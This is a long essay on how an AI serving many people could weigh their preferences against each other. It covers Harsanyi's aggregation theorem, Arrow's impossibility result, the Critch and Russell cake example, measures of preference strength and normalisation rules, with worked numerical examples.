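Another objection came from bargaining. One agent wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 90% turned into staples. Without an AI they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. Suppose the AI must leave neither worse off than the fight would. It can't choose paperclips for certain, because the staple-lover's chance would fall from 30% to zero, and it can't choose staples for the same reason. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance, so the AI has to prefer the toss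 to either result. No agent that maximises expected utility can do that, because the value of a toss always lies between the values of its results.

One proposed solution was to toss the coin before building the AI, and then build one that maximises the winner's utility. Both agents get their 0.5, and the finished AI satisfies the premises. The commenter who had raised the problem objected that the agents had already found the fair compromise themselves, and that the resulting AI did not embody it. This hardly matters if the purpose is to get two hostile parties to agree, but it matters more if the AI will have to make new compromises that nobody foresaw.

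Others asked about parliamentary models, in which delegates for different views bargain over each decision and nobody writes down a weight. A defender conceded that any choice that can't be improved for everyone also maximises some weighted sum, but denied that a parliament therefore "reduces" to maximising one, because the computation is so different. If it did, he wrote, every computation that outputs a whole number above 1 would reduce to multiplying primes. He was right that the methods differ, but the weights implied by a parliament's decisions may change from one decision to the next, and then both sides can lose, as they did when the AI kept choosing B.

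### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to Harsanyi's claim to have justified utilitarianism, because his utility functions record which gambles people would take, not the well-being that utilitarians wanted to add up.

Adding up utilities can give a different result from adding up well-being. Suppose that well-being has a measure of its own, and that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, two people have 5 units of well-being each in one outcome, while in the other one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both. The utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and about 3.2 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome is better by Harsanyi's sum. The same square root means that each person would prefer 5 units for certain to a coin toss between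 10 and 0. On Harsanyi's premises, an AI's attitude to inequality between people has to match people's attitude to risk in their own lives.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is largely about words. She argues that before the 1940s, "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. In a comparison that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow from her, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying to fit them through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height, surface area or volume. If "well-being" was just as imprecise, Harsanyi was free to define it using gambles, and there was no other quantity he failed to add up.

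Sen and Weymark's objection is less of a problem for preference utilitarians because they don't aim to maximise well-being. But a similar objection applies if what should count is how strongly people want things. Ann was willing to give up her present job only for a 70% chance of the one in Lisbon. She may be fond of her job or may just hate risking unemployment, and we can't tell which from the 0.7. Someone who thinks that all of Ann's preferences count, including those about risk, can use the number as it stands, but measuring how attached she is to her job takes more information.

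### Fair lotteries

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that a society should maximise expected utility. A LessWrong commenter's objection to Mennen illustrates his point. Six people want an indivisible slice of pie, and the fair way to choose who gets it is to roll a die. But each of the six possible results is as unfair as the others, so the AI would have to prefer the die roll to every one of its results.

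If Uma and Victor have equal weights, the AI values (1, 0), (0, 1) and a coin toss between them at 0.5 each. Diamond would say the toss is better because it gives Victor a fair chance. This view breaks the condition that a shared side-chance makes no difference. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, that condition lets us replace (0, 1) with (1, 0) inside the toss. Both outcomes are then (1, 0), so the toss is only as good as (1, 0). Diamond's view doesn't break the Pareto condition, since Uma prefers (1, 0) and Victor prefers the toss.

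If the coin comes up heads, an AI that favours lotteries in this way will prefer another toss to delivering (1, 0). It will therefore keep tossing unless it takes into account that Victor has already had his chance.

The usual way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is a different outcome from losing because the AI picked someone else. If Victor minds the difference, his utility function can include it, and then a weighted sum may favour the draw. This seems to me the right answer for a preference utilitarian. If nobody minds how the pie was allocated, an AI that insists on a lottery is acting on its designers' values rather than on anyone's preferences. A defender of Diamond can accept that and treat it as an objection to preference utilitarianism, since fairness might matter even to people who have never thought about it.

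### People who believe different things

So far everyone has agreed on the odds. Economists call this risk, as in roulette, and use "uncertainty" for cases such as a horse race, where people supply their own probabilities. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) write that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend well from risk to uncertainty, which they treat as a more serious problem than Sen's objection.

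*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the split.

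No fixed weights reliably produce the same outcome as the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, with the rest going to Bob, the robot gives him the cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it always splits the cake, and above 2/3 it always gives it to Alice. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but Critch and Russell find that the results are still worse than the bet for at least one of the two people.

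They then prove that the robot must instead judge how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the robot has observed. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so her weight is now nine times his, and she gets the cake. After a second, independent prediction with the same result, her weight would be 81 times his. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which both people have the same beliefs, so their relative weights never change.

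The starting weights still have to be chosen, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one set over another. In the cake example, the robot makes the bet if Alice's starting weight is between about 0.18 and 0.82. With a starting weight of 0.1, the robot splits the cake if it is red and gives it all to Bob if it is green.

It is also doubtful whether the robot should respect this kind of agreement. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. If the true chance of a red cake is 50%, each can expect 15 from the bet, which is less than the 20 each would get from splitting the cake. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of them can expect no more than 15. Over time, this rule would also take influence away from people for being bad at prediction, which has no obvious connection with how much their preferences should count.

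In the discussion of Mennen's post, one participant argued that a Friendly AI could avoid the problem because it would estimate probabilities better than anyone else. It could follow the preferences people would have if they shared its estimates. Those preferences would all rest on the same beliefs, so fixed weights would work again. In Mongin and Pivato's terms, this limits the AI's deference to people's *ex ante* preferences, the ones they hold before they know how things turn out.

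This looks like the better policy for an AI that already exists and deserves that much trust, but it is harder to get agreement on it before the AI is built. Critch and Russell were thinking of nations that must decide whether to share a powerful AI or race to build their own. A nation that believes its own forecasts will be less willing to share an AI that ignores those forecasts, and the bet in the cake example shows how much each side may think it is giving up.

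### Rankings alone

A designer who gives up on utility functions altogether could have the AI use only the order in which each person ranks the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this fails too. He asked for a rule with four properties:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always gives a complete ranking that does not run in a circle.
- It respects the Pareto condition.
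- It satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that how it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- It has no dictator, a person whose strict preferences it always follows whatever everyone else wants.

With three or more options, no rule has all four properties. Majority voting lacks the first. If one voter ranks X over Y over Z, another Y over Z over X, and another Z over X over Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A rule that gives 2 points for a top place, 1 for a middle place and 0 for a bottom place lacks the third. If Uma ranks X over Y over Z, and Victor ranks Y over X over Z, then X and Y tie with 3 points each. If Victor moves Z above X, Y beats X by 3 to 2, although neither person has changed their mind about X and Y.

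We can prove the theorem for two people as follows. Suppose that Uma prefers X to Y, Victor prefers Y to X, and the AI sides with Uma. By independence, it must side with her whenever they disagree about X and Y in this way. Now let Uma rank X over Y over Z, and Victor rank Y over Z over X. The AI puts X above Y because it sides with Uma there, and Y above Z because both people do. So it must put X above Z, again siding with Uma against Victor. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that the AI must side with Uma on every pair, which makes her a dictator. If the AI instead ranks X and Y equally, it must still put X above Z when Uma and Victor have these same rankings. The repeated argument then shows that it must side with Uma on every pair, including X and Y, which contradicts the tie.

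Arrow's rule uses only rankings. Sen showed that using utility functions instead doesn't help unless we can also compare utilities between people. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want engineers to use these results when they automate the sharing of scarce resources. Their paper, *Welfarist Control Design*, states the point for rules that may use each person's full utility function but must give the same answer when we rescale any one person's. With at least three options, the only such rules that satisfy the Pareto condition, independence and a continuity condition are dictatorships.

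Applying these conditions to Uma's and Victor's original utilities shows why the extra information is useless. Uma puts Y at 1 and Z at 3, and Victor puts Y at 2 and Z at 1. By independence, only these four numbers can affect how the AI ranks Y against Z. But we can rescale Uma's pair into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 0 and 1,000, and do the same to Victor's, without changing the AI's ranking. The AI can therefore use only the fact that Uma prefers Z and Victor prefers Y. These are just rankings, so Arrow's argument applies. Uma's utility function also contains information about how the gap between Y and Z compares with the gap between X and Y, but the AI can't use it because independence rules out considering X when ranking Y against Z.

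This does not contradict Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns one population with one set of preferences, for which some weights will always work. Arrow and Sen asked for a rule that takes any population's preferences and produces the AI's ranking. So an AI can have weights, but no rule that meets all of these conditions can derive them from preferences alone. Hall and colleagues add that if we can compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss, the same conditions lead to a weighted sum, and treating everyone alike makes the weights equal.

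### What each escape gives up

The remaining premise is that the AI can rank every pair of options. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops it for both the individuals and society, and derives a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. An AI built this way could hold that Victor's weight is between 1 and 5, and rank one option above another only if the first comes out higher at every weight in that range. It would rank X below both Y and Z but could not rank Y against Z, because their order changes at a weight of 2. This represents the designers' doubts honestly, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do when Uma and Victor are waiting for an answer, and doing nothing may be one of the options it can't rank.

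| Way to avoid choosing weights | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Maximise the expected value of the smaller utility, or penalise inequality | The Pareto condition |
| Maximise the smaller expected utility, or favour fair lotteries | Expected-utility maximisation by the AI |
| Rank options only when every weight in a range agrees | A complete ranking |
| Take majority votes | A ranking without circles |
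| Give points for position, or put everyone on a common scale | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Bargain from a disagreement point, what each party gets without a deal | Part of independence, since the result also depends on that point |
| Follow one person | Impartiality |

Some of these conditions are much worse to give up than others. An AI that breaks the Pareto condition can choose an option that everyone likes less than another, and one whose rankings run in a circle may have no best option to choose. Independence seems the least harmful to give up. The choice between Y and Z may then depend on how Uma and Victor feel about X, which is strange when nobody is going to choose X, but it need not make either of them worse off. Giving up independence also lets the AI compare the sizes of the gaps between a person's preferences, which is the only information that utility functions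 add to rankings.

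## Can the strength of different people's preferences be measured?

Even if an AI is justified in comparing the gaps within Uma's utility function, it still has to compare them with the gaps in Victor's. If desires have a strength of their own, as Pruss suggested, designers could try to measure it and use the result to convert between the two scales. The measure would have to track a real fact about a person, and that fact would have to be a reason to count the person's preferences more or less. Height, for example, meets the first condition but not the second.

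### Comparing whole lives

We could ask people whether they would rather be Uma, with her tastes, in state Z, or Victor, with his tastes, in state Y. The answer is an *extended preference*, which ranks combinations of a situation and the preferences one would have in it. If everyone had the same extended preferences, a single utility function would cover both Uma's life and Victor's, and a one-unit difference in utility would represent the same strength of preference in each. The method has some moral appeal, since whoever answers has to imagine living both lives.

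But people's extended preferences differ. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes Paul, who would rather be a poor artist who loves art than a rich banker who loves banking. Rob, who has a banker's preferences, ranks the two lives the other way round. An AI that combines their rankings still needs to decide how much weight to give each one.

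A person's extended preferences can also change during their life. Voorhoeve scores lives from 0 to 1 by asking about gambles, as we did with Ann. Suppose business school would turn Paul into a successful banker with a banker's preferences. By Paul's present standards, his own life scores 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. Once he is a banker, he would score the banker's life at 1.

If the AI judges each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, business school takes him from 0.8 to 1, and the AI should favour it even though the idea appals him. If the AI judges both lives by his present preferences, it respects his refusal. But his preferences may change anyway, through new friends or the passage of time. Still judging by his old preferences, the AI would then give 0.3 to a man who thinks his life could not be better, and would count changing him back as a gain. Averaging his preferences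 over time doesn't help much. After thirty years with an artist's preferences and ten with a banker's, Paul would supposedly benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, even though he now sees no value in them.

The step from 0.8 to 1 has another weakness. The two numbers come from different utility functions, and we can compare them only because Voorhoeve scaled both functions from 0 to 1. Extended preferences were supposed to make such scaling conventions unnecessary.

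Voorhoeve concludes that we should judge lives by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, the mathematician Marcus Pivato (2009) points out that somebody has to turn such a list into a single number, and that deciding how much health counts against friendship, for people with very different goals, comes close to the problem the list was meant to avoid.

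### Willingness to pay

Money seems to provide a common unit for comparing the strength of people's preferences. An AI could ask each person how much they would pay to get their way, then add up the answers.

Suppose the AI has to decide whether planes may land at night. Rosa, who has savings of $1,000, would give up a tenth of them to stop the flights. Henry, who has $1,000,000, would give up a thousandth of his to keep them. He bids $1,000 and she bids $100, so the flights continue. It would take eleven people like Rosa to outbid him. If their savings were swapped and each would still give up the same share, Rosa would bid $100,000 and Henry would bid $1. The flights would then stop, even though neither had changed their mind about the noise.

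Willingness to pay reflects what Rosa would give up for a quiet night. But her bid depends on her savings as well as on how much she wants the quiet, and her savings are no reason to give her preference less weight. Pivato explains the bias by saying that a dollar usually means less to the rich than to the poor. This is very plausible, but it is a comparison between people, so anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless can't use it as an objection to willingness to pay.

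*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) raises a more technical objection to "money-metric" utilities, which express how well off each household would be as a sum of money. In one of its examples, adding these sums across households selects a policy, but no common unit fits all the households' numbers, so the total does not measure any quantity. The paper also shows that the best-known ways of combining preferences among gambles each have a common unit and disagree only because their units differ. An AI designer who uses one of these methods can therefore avoid the incoherence but still has to choose a unit.

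Time might be a fairer measure. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) suggests comparing lollipops and pinpricks with five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge, since everyone has very roughly the same amount of time. This removes most of Henry's advantage, but an hour doesn't matter equally to everyone. A retired man may queue for two hours for something, while a woman with two jobs and a sick child can't spare twenty minutes for it, even if she wants it more.

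### How strongly a desire is felt

The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth wanted to measure pleasure itself. His unit was the smallest increase a person can notice, and he treated these units as equal for everyone. Suppose Uma can distinguish ten levels of satisfaction between Y and Z, and Victor can distinguish thirty. In a move from Z to Y, Uma loses ten units and Victor gains thirty, so the AI should choose Y.

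A person can notice finer differences without caring more about them. A wine taster may distinguish twenty grades of wine where most of us find four, but she need not want the best bottle five times as much as we do. She may also notice only five grades of toothache, yet gladly drink the worst wine to ease her toothache by one grade. If we give each step of taste the same weight as each step of pain, we contradict her own choices. A defender of Edgeworth can answer that we should count only steps in her overall satisfaction, though these are much harder to detect.

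Edgeworth's count also has trouble with the second test. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he proposed the greatest total utility as the basis for arbitration between self-interested parties, but people will not voluntarily accept a settlement that leaves them worse off than before. Uma can reasonably ask why Victor's finer sensitivity obliges her to give way. A utilitarian can answer that Victor's thirty units are more of what matters, but this assumes that the steps are equal in value as well as equally hard to notice.

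Brain measurements might do better. Russell mentions dopamine levels and the electrical activity of neurons related to pleasure and pain. In *Intraspecific economics*, the philosopher Armin Schulz (2025) sees some reason to think that increasingly specific comparisons of felt pleasure are possible. But he adds that people value some things that feel bad, such as calling out racist behaviour even when it causes a painful scene. An AI that measured only pleasure would give hardly any weight to Tomasik's fasting monk.

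We could instead measure how much a desire draws someone's attention and how hard it is for them to think about something else. This works for hunger and fear but much less well for considered judgements. A father may go months without thinking about his will and still care more about it than about an itch that distracts him all afternoon. Hausman's account of comparisons in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* would exclude all these measures. He holds that comparing how well two people's preferences are satisfied means comparing how far the world matches what each of them prefers, not comparing their mental or physical states.

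### How long a desire lasts

We can at least measure how long a desire lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* that, other things equal, a desire's moral weight is proportional to how long someone has it.

In Bostrom's main example, Alice and Bob live for two hours each, and you will paint a wall after both are dead. Alice wants it yellow throughout her life, while Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. All three desires are equally intense and equally well informed. If duration doesn't matter, the three colours are equally good, because each satisfies one desire. Bostrom objects that this counts Bob for more than Alice merely because he changed his mind, since yellow would satisfy Alice completely, while blue or green would satisfy Bob only by half.

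Bostrom divides each life into minutes and gives every minute the same weight. Yellow gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each. If three people shared Bob's desires, blue and green would get 180 each and outweigh yellow.

This is a good argument that duration matters, but duration can't replace strength. In Bostrom's formula, the weight of each minute also depends on how strong the desire is, and he explicitly sets aside the problem of comparing strengths between people. If Bob's desire for green were twice as strong as Alice's for yellow, the two colours would tie at 120, but we couldn't find out whether it was twice as strong by measuring durations.

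If desires are weighted by how long they last, past desires still count. Bostrom imagines a sailor, Simbad, who wanted a burial at sea until the last week of his life and then asked for the local churchyard. The later wish might take priority because it was better informed, or because he had wanted a fitting end all along. If no explanation of this kind applies, Bostrom accepts that someone who cares only about satisfying desires should bury him at sea. This is close to the averaging over time that Voorhoeve rejected in Paul's case. Bostrom also considers counting desires only while a person is conscious of having them. A grudge that a man broods over for an hour a day would then get far more weight than a woman's equally strong love of her country, if she thinks about it only twice a year.

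### Oesterheld's formalisation

All these measures start from people whom we have already identified as having preferences. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to derive the preferences from physics. His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of finitely many states, with a fixed rule that turns the present state of the whole world into the next. Nothing in it is labelled as an agent. The method has five steps:

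1. Take any pattern on a finite set of cells at a given moment. Oesterheld calls it a structure.
2. Treat every possible utility function u as a hypothesis about the structure's purpose, namely that someone who wanted to maximise u chose it.
3. Work out how probable each hypothesis is, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

   P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

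4. Multiply the value that each u gives to the history of the world by the probability of that u, and add the results. This is the structure's welfare.
5. Add up the welfare of all structures at all times.

In step 3, P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of the goal u before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher prior. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted u would pick this structure. It is high if the structure is good at promoting u and few other structures are as good. A stone therefore doesn't count as wanting disorder to increase, because disorder would increase about as much without it. Dividing by P(structure) makes the probabilities of all possible goals add up to 1 for each structure.

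None of this fixes the scale of u. Oesterheld acknowledges that 2u would count for more in the sum than u, but he chooses to "ignore the problem", or to hope that treating all structures by the same procedure is fair enough. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't limit the size of the utility functions. Since u and 2u rank actions the same way, they explain a structure equally well, so no evidence can change the relative probability that the prior gives them. If u runs from 0 to 1 and the prior treats u and 2u as equally likely, the structure's preference gets an average weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The weight is 1.1 if the prior favours u by nine to one, and 1.9 if it favours 2u by nine to one.

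Favouring simple hypotheses makes this worse. Multiplying u by 10 to the power of 100 takes only a few extra symbols. Even if those symbols make the hypothesis a billion times less probable, its utilities are so much larger that it outweighs all the hypotheses with modest utilities. There are always larger numbers with short descriptions, so the structure's welfare has no finite value. Oesterheld suggests in a footnote that utilities could be restricted to an interval such as 0 to 1. This prevents infinite totals, but it is a convention about scale, like Dolores's universal range, and does not measure anyone's strength of desire.

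The prior still affects the weights even when every utility function that expresses a preference is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Consider two hypotheses about a thermostat: it wants a certain temperature, or its utility function is constant, which means it doesn't care about anything. Suppose its design is 1,000 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second. If the prior makes the first hypothesis 1,000 times less plausible than the second, the two end up equally probable, and the thermostat's preference gets a weight of 0.5. If the prior makes it 100,000 times less plausible, the weight is about 0.01, a fiftyfold difference. Having goals explains a human being so much better that a human might get a weight near 1 under either prior.

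Oesterheld calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. The sum is also incomputable, so it is hard to check whether they do. His probabilities measure how well a goal explains a structure. He does not claim that they reveal a hidden strength of desire, since in his view a structure has no true utility function. A chess program's goal explains its design better than any one goal explains most people, but that hardly shows that the program's desire to win is stronger than any desire those people have.

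### The case for optimism

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another without anyone ever discovering it. Russell illustrates the point with Alice, who would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick whether she values them at +1 and −1 or at +1,000 and −1,000.

Russell is nevertheless "far less pessimistic" than Jevons. If Alice's and Bob's brains, faces and behaviour respond to a lollipop in nearly the same way, he finds it odd to insist that one enjoys it a thousand or a million times more than the other. He expects people's scales to differ, but usually not by very large factors. Machines could start with fairly broad estimates of each person's scale and refine them by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience.

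As in Pruss's brownie example, watching what people choose would not be enough to measure how strong their preferences are. The machine needs other evidence, such as smiles or brain activity, and an assumption about how that evidence relates to the strength of a preference. If Bob smiles twice as broadly, he may enjoy the lollipop twice as much or just be more demonstrative. But we make allowances for reserved friends, and a machine that knew how widely people vary in expressiveness could do the same.

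Pivato thinks people can clearly make at least crude comparisons. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, few would deny that she is better off. He argues that such comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief or quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. He also points out that people compare their own past and possible future selves, as when they say they were happier at university than at school, or decide whether to have psychotherapy. Those selves can differ in personality and values almost as much as two people do. Paul's case is a reason for caution, because the self who makes the comparison may judge the other by its own values.

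How much this helps depends on how rough the comparison is. Suppose the evidence shows that one unit on Victor's small scale is worth between a third of a unit and three units on Uma's. That rules out the weight of 1,000 and settles every conflict in which one person gains more than three times as many units as the other loses. It doesn't settle the choice between Y and Z, because that depends on whether Victor's unit is worth more than two of Uma's. Zara and Juan's case is easier partly because it turns on who is better off. Summing preferences requires knowing whose gain is larger, and the worse-off person does not always gain more.

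Some philosophers have argued from evolution that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. Human livers work in much the same way because natural selection favoured livers that work well and because all humans share ancestors. Strength of preference might be similar across people for the same reasons. Schulz sets out this argument in order to repair it, and finds two gaps. Broadly similar traits can still differ in ways that matter, just as one sugar maple leaf may be twice as wide as another. People may also learn from their culture how intensely to want things. For example, Stoics recommended restraint in their lectures, while the biblical Jacob tears his clothes in grief and refuses comfort.

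Schulz models a society founded by ten families, each with its own farming method and a utility scale represented by a number from 1 to 100. The founding myth comes from the family with the best farming method, and children learn both that family's method and its utility scale from the myth. Over generations the scales converge, although they have no effect on anyone's survival. In one run they end up between 70 and 80, and in another between 25 and 35. The convergence follows largely from the assumption that children learn from the myth, and Schulz concedes that people may learn only how to express the intensity of their preferences. If he is right, comparisons of intensity are more likely to work within a culture than between cultures, which is unfortunate for an AI meant to serve all of humanity.

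*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says Russell himself lists social choice, the problem of combining different people's preferences, among the difficulties of his approach. In a later exchange, Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replied that plural values are "far from impossible to handle", giving the example of an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Such an AI needs a common scale, which Russell hopes in his book that machines can learn. The book also mentions the blunter option of saying "Tough luck!" and assuming that everyone has the same scale even if they don't. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* in effect takes this option, so a person with weak opinions about who should get a heart counts as much as one with strong opinions.

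### Animals and digital minds

Russell observes that humans are already utility monsters relative to rats and bacteria, whose preferences we mostly ignore when we set public policy. Most people find this acceptable, but it requires comparing preferences across species, and the evidence for that is much worse than for comparisons between people. Rats share ancestors and much of their brain chemistry with us, but they can't tell us whether they would rather be human, so any extended preference between the two lives would be a human's. They have no money, so we can't measure their willingness to pay. If we compare neural activity instead, we have to decide whether a strong response in a small brain counts as much as one in a large brain.

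How to measure time is itself controversial for digital minds. Bostrom measures time for uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers, by how much they experience. An upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain gets a thousand times the weight per hour, so its desire would tie with the opposite desire of a thousand equally passionate people. If its owner doubles the computer's speed, the upload outweighs all of them combined. Bostrom argues that a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses between steps, and that pauses should add nothing. Otherwise anyone could give a wish overwhelming weight by spending long enough in storage. Oesterheld's sum includes every structure at every time step, so a paused upload would seem to keep adding to its weight while it experiences nothing.

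Engineers can read every number in a program, which nobody can do with a brain. But large numbers in a program's memory are not evidence of strong desires, because rescaling its ratings of its options may leave its behaviour unchanged. Its words are not evidence either if it learned to describe anguish from what people have written. Evolution gives us some reason to think that another person who cries out in pain feels roughly what we would feel, but it gives us no reason to think this of a program.

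## Do rules that put utilities on a common scale work?

If nobody can measure how strong Uma's preferences are compared with Victor's, a designer can still weight them with a normalisation rule. The designer chooses one statistic of a utility function, such as the gap between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes, and rescales everyone's function so that this statistic is the same for all. Dolores's universal range was a rule of this kind. Such rules are attractive because a newcomer gets a weight automatically, without anyone judging what the newcomer wants.

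### Three rules

Range normalisation gives everyone's worst outcome the number 0 and their best outcome the number 1. If u is a person's original utility function, the rescaled one is

r(x) = (u(x) − worst) / (best − worst)

where best and worst are the highest and lowest values of u. The rule dates from at least 1951. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan, apparently after a conversation.

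Variance normalisation equalises how widely each person's utilities are spread:

z(x) = (u(x) − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is the average of u over all outcomes. The variance is the average squared difference between u and its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

The third rule starts from a basket of familiar things, such as a week's food and a day off work, and makes it worth 1 to everyone:

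b(x) = u(x) / (u with the basket − u without it)

In all three formulas, the number we divide by sets the person's weight. Doubling it makes each unit on the person's original scale count half as much. Subtracting the worst value or the mean makes no difference to the AI's choices.

We can apply the first two rules to Uma, whose utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 3, and to Victor, whose utilities on the small scale are 0, 2 and 1. The table keeps X at 0 under both rules to make the numbers easier to compare.

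| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma, range | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Victor, range | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.33 | **1.5** |
| Uma, variance | 0 | 0.80 | 2.41 |
| Victor, variance | 0 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Sum | 0 | 3.25 | **3.63** |

Both rules choose Z. We saw earlier that Y beats Z only if one of Victor's units is worth more than two of Uma's. Range normalisation makes one of his units worth 1.5 of hers, and variance normalisation makes it worth about 1.53. Victor can no longer win by scaling up all his utilities, because his range and standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

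### Armstrong's reading

It is hard to see what we are claiming about two people when we set their ranges equal. Armstrong (2019) offered an interpretation in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. Imagine that you could change who controls the AI's decisions by accepting something worse elsewhere in your life. The most utility you would give up is your price, and the rule divides your utility function by it. Different rules correspond to different changes of control. For Uma and Victor, the prices are:

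| Rule | What the person pays for | Uma's price | Victor's price | Victor's weight if Uma's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Taking control from a nemesis who wants the worst for them | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Max-mean | Taking control from a random process | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Mean-min | Replacing the nemesis with a random process | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Mean difference | Getting the better of two random outcomes instead of the worse | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

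All four weights are below 2, so these rules all choose Z. Variance normalisation doesn't fit the scheme, because it depends on the squares of utilities.

In an earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong found max-mean the most appealing rule, because an agent's job is to get from a random outcome to the best one. He thought it odd for the worst possible outcome to affect the scale, and suspected that letting it do so would encourage extortion.

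On Armstrong's reading, Uma and Victor each state, in their own units, how much it matters to them who runs the AI, and each rule treats the two amounts as equal. Someone who would hardly notice who ran the AI therefore counts the same as someone whose life depended on it.

### Deleting an option that nobody wanted

Suppose X turns out to be impossible. Uma and Victor both liked it least, so ruling it out should change nothing. But with only Y and Z left, range normalisation gives Uma 0 for Y and 1 for Z, and Victor the reverse, so the two states now tie with a total of 1 each. Variance normalisation also produces a tie, because the gap between Y and Z is two standard deviations for each person. Mennen, who worked out the variance case in *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, found this violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives "even more frightening" than the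 rule's other problems.

Nobody's preferences between Y and Z have changed, but removing X changes both people's scales. Uma's range falls by a third, from 3 to 2, while Victor's falls by half, from 2 to 1. His weight relative to hers therefore rises from 1.5 to 2, the ratio at which Y and Z tie.

Adding a bad option can even reverse the result. Suppose we replace X with a state Q, which Victor puts at 0 and Uma at −3. Nobody wants Q, and the AI will never choose it. But Uma's dread of Q makes her range 6, so range normalisation gives Victor three times her weight and the AI picks Y instead of Z.

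Armstrong notes that no normalisation rule can keep the result from depending on which options are included without violating the Pareto condition or creating a dictator. The designers will therefore have to decide which options count, and that decision will affect whose preferences win.

### One decision at a time, or all at once

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord distinguish *narrow* rules from *broad* ones. A narrow rule rescales everyone's utilities for each decision, using only the options then available, while a broad rule fixes the scales once, using all the decisions that might arise.

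Narrow rules are easy to apply but ignore how much is at stake. Suppose a new road would demolish Uma's house and save Victor two minutes a day. With two options, a narrow rule gives each person's favourite 1 and the other 0, so Uma and Victor tie. In a larger group, the rule turns every choice between two options into a majority vote, so it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, as the paper proves.

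Under a broad rule, the demolition of Uma's house can count for far more than Victor's two minutes. But to apply the rule, the AI must know roughly how losing a house compares with everything else that could ever happen to Uma. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that people will often have no idea, but reply that they are offering a criterion of what is right, which need not be a usable procedure. That reply is fair in philosophy, but an AI's designers need something the AI can at least approximate.

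### An odd number of stars

A commenter in the 2012 LessWrong discussion of Dolores's proposal raised a further problem with a broad range rule. Two agents, A and B, have identical preferences, except that A strongly wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. As long as nobody can change the number of stars, A and B behave the same way.

Suppose an apple is worth 1 to both A and B, and an odd number of stars is worth 99 to A and nothing to B. A's utilities then run from 0 to 100 and B's from 0 to 1. After range normalisation, an apple is worth 0.01 to A and 1 to B. The AI would therefore give one apple to B rather than one apple each to 99 people like A.

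The commenter first wrote that the rule would treat A as a utility monster. Another user pointed out that normalising had lowered A's utilities for ordinary things, and asked whether the monster was actually B. The commenter agreed. The mistake is easy to make because A has the extravagant wish.

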